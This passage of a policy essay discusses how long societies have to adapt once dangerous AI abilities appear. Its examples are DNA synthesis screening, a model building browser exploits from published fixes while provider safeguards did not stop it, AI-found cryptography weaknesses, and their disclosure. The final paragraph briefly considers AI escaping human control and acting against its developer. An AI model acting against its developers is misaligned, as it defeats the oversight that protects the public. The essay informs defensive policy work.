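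Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. The policy still has large gaps. It doesn't apply outside the United States, and it doesn't cover privately funded buyers or old benchtop machines, though it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy those machines back. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can also alter an organism without ordering its DNA from scratch. The agency in charge, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has a lot to do quickly and no guarantee of enough money.

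Congress could close the first gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological threats, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the system designed for federally funded science is workable and that legislators already have a text that would extend it to other buyers. A supplier that screens orders to keep its federal customers might also find it simplest to screen every order, as Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes.

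The law is less settled in Europe. Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory across the EU, but such proposals usually take a year or more to become law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad sooner than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to comply. This is plausible for large exporters but less so for small suppliers that sell only at home.

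*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the industry meets both targets, some suppliers will let a dangerous order through. Suppliers should therefore report refusals to a central body, so that one refusal can start an investigation. Monrad and colleagues also want honest customers to keep cheap and easy access, which medical research depends on.

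Progress has been slow compared with the lags measured for other abilities. In early 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Toner took this to mean the buffer for that ability had already begun. The American policy came about 20 months later and won't fully apply for almost another year. Nobody has measured the lag for biological abilities, so it is unclear whether the screening will arrive in time.

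### Software fixes that help attackers

Hackers need an unpatched computer system to attack, and they can learn where to look from the fix itself. Many software makers publish the code of a fix before the update reaches users, leaving an interval called the patch gap. Exploiting this gap used to require expertise that few people had.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could build attacks from security fixes. For each of six versions of the Firefox browser released between 17 September and 26 October, they gave the model only the information available at release. It produced a working attack on all six. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords from a user who only visited a web page. Firefox has about 200 million users.

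The researchers allowed up to 48 hours for each attack, and the fastest took 12 hours. The $1,000 cost of each attack excludes the more than $100,000 they had first spent on preparation and experiments. A less experienced group might have to spend much more before its first success. But no provider's safeguards interfered, even though Z.ai had said it was using its two-week delay to strengthen its safeguards.

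Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 testing GLM-5.3 against Google's Chrome, where it failed. They warn against taking much comfort from this, since a better set-up or a stronger model might succeed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

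Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If a fix appears in public code a full week before the update, an attacker who needs two days to work out an attack has five days left to use it, and one who needs 12 hours has six and a half. Even daily updates could leave the fastest attacker half a day. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them faster.

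People who install updates late will still be exposed. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally protects these users by keeping detailed bug reports private for several months. This helps less once a model can work out the flaw from the published code. Keeping all the code secret would not fully protect them either. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes, and complete attacks from 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public.

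Defenders can fix more security flaws when they have early access to strong models. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws in Firefox 148 after searching with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 flaws that the company fixed in Firefox 150. This is the best public evidence that defenders can fix many flaws during a delay. However, each fix could also have given attackers a clue if Mozilla had published it too early. Giving defenders better tools for finding flaws is therefore risky unless updates reach users quickly.

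### A clearinghouse for flaws

Not all software makers can handle hundreds of reports of new flaws at once, and several teams may be searching the same program. The June order creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the work. The Treasury Department sets it up in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to keep searches from overlapping, confirm that reported flaws are real, and help decide which fixes should go out first.

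Confirming and sorting the flaws could take as long as the buffer itself. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. If the clearinghouse confirmed and passed on 50 every day, it would need 200 days to get through 10,000, slightly longer than even the generous estimate of the buffer above. It would need to start with the worst flaws in widely used software and use AI for some of the checking.

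The clearinghouse also can't make a company fix a flaw. Under the order, CISA must issue directives that speed up cyber defence, but these bind only federal agencies. They reach some private firms indirectly, because the government often writes them into its contracts. A private hospital with no federal contract could learn about a flaw from the clearinghouse and still lack the staff to fix it. However, the order also directs CISA to help state and local authorities and infrastructure operators get defensive services, which may include access to the most advanced models.

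A central collection of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. The clearinghouse should therefore keep the technical details only until the software's maker has them, and give everyone else just enough information to protect themselves. A good public measure of its work would be the time from a confirmed report to a repaired system, because counting only the flaws it receives would reward finding flaws more than fixing them.

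### The cryptography discoveries of December 2026

No dangerous model has been released yet, and the United States is now trying to use this time to prevent harm. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) explained that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies reported them to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They say the public faces no immediate threat.

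Three days earlier, the government had announced that AI companies had disclosed such discoveries. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and was designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies also backed a faster move.

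A warning that is specific enough to act on can also help an attacker. The NSA's guidance partly avoids this by telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that it doesn't approve for these networks, without saying that anyone has broken them. Attackers therefore learn less about which method is weak or why.

Replacing the encryption will take far longer than four or five months. An order President Trump signed in June gives agencies until 2030 to protect the key exchange of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027, which suggests well-staffed technology companies can go much faster. Because the companies are keeping their exact discovery dates private, outsiders can't calculate how much of the delay has passed.

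The buffer has already ended for some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they are able to. New encryption will protect future messages but not the copies already collected, so agencies should start with the information that must stay secret longest. They also need to be able to change algorithms again, since AI may find weaknesses in the replacements. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability as the real measure of readiness.

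Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that cryptography has become strong because researchers openly try to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the second argument does not depend on her authority, because two companies had just made such discoveries separately and a third could well do the same.

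Her argument implies that secrecy can help only for a limited time, though she accepts that researchers may need time to assess a discovery and prepare a response. Keeping the methods private gives banks and governments time to replace weak encryption while others catch up. If they treat the secrecy as permanent and put off the work, their encryption will still be weak when others learn the methods.

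### When defences come too late

Cryptography was unusually well prepared because the replacement standards already existed. Other defences have to start from scratch. The fastest vaccine against Covid-19 reached the public nearly 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturing enough for everyone took much longer. Against a new pathogen, a buffer of a few months would mainly help to expand existing defences, such as disease monitoring, protective equipment and factories that can switch to a new vaccine. Toner and Gronvall both want more investment in vaccines as well as DNA screening. That investment has to begin years before anyone knows which pathogen to expect.

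Buffers can also overlap. If a dangerous new ability appears every two months and defenders need eight months to prepare for each, they will always have four projects under way. A small water company might have one employee working on all of them. Toner admits that if AI advances this fast, with economic disruption and international crises at the same time, she doesn't like society's chances.

In the worst case, there is no buffer. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking. Defenders would get no warning, and no developer could withhold the new capability. An authority can prepare for this only by strengthening defences against worse attacks than it has seen so far, and by planning how to restore essential services after an attack succeeds.

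Some harms have no scarce input to control. A person who makes fake sexual images of a classmate needs only a photograph and a computer, so no supplier can refuse the order, as a company that screens DNA orders can. Police and schools can act, and websites can remove the images, but only after the images have been made. Fraud is easier to resist because the criminal usually has to receive money, and a bank can delay or reverse a payment.

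The adaptation buffer also offers little protection against AI that escapes human control. The approach assumes that a new ability is fairly safe in the hands of its first developer and becomes more dangerous as it spreads. But an AI that acted against its developer's wishes could cause harm before any open-weight model had caught up. Toner says that her argument is about misuse. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves. DNA screening might still block an order placed by such a system. However, an authority worried about loss of control would also need to monitor the largest training runs and test models before anyone, including the developer's own staff, gives them much freedom to act.
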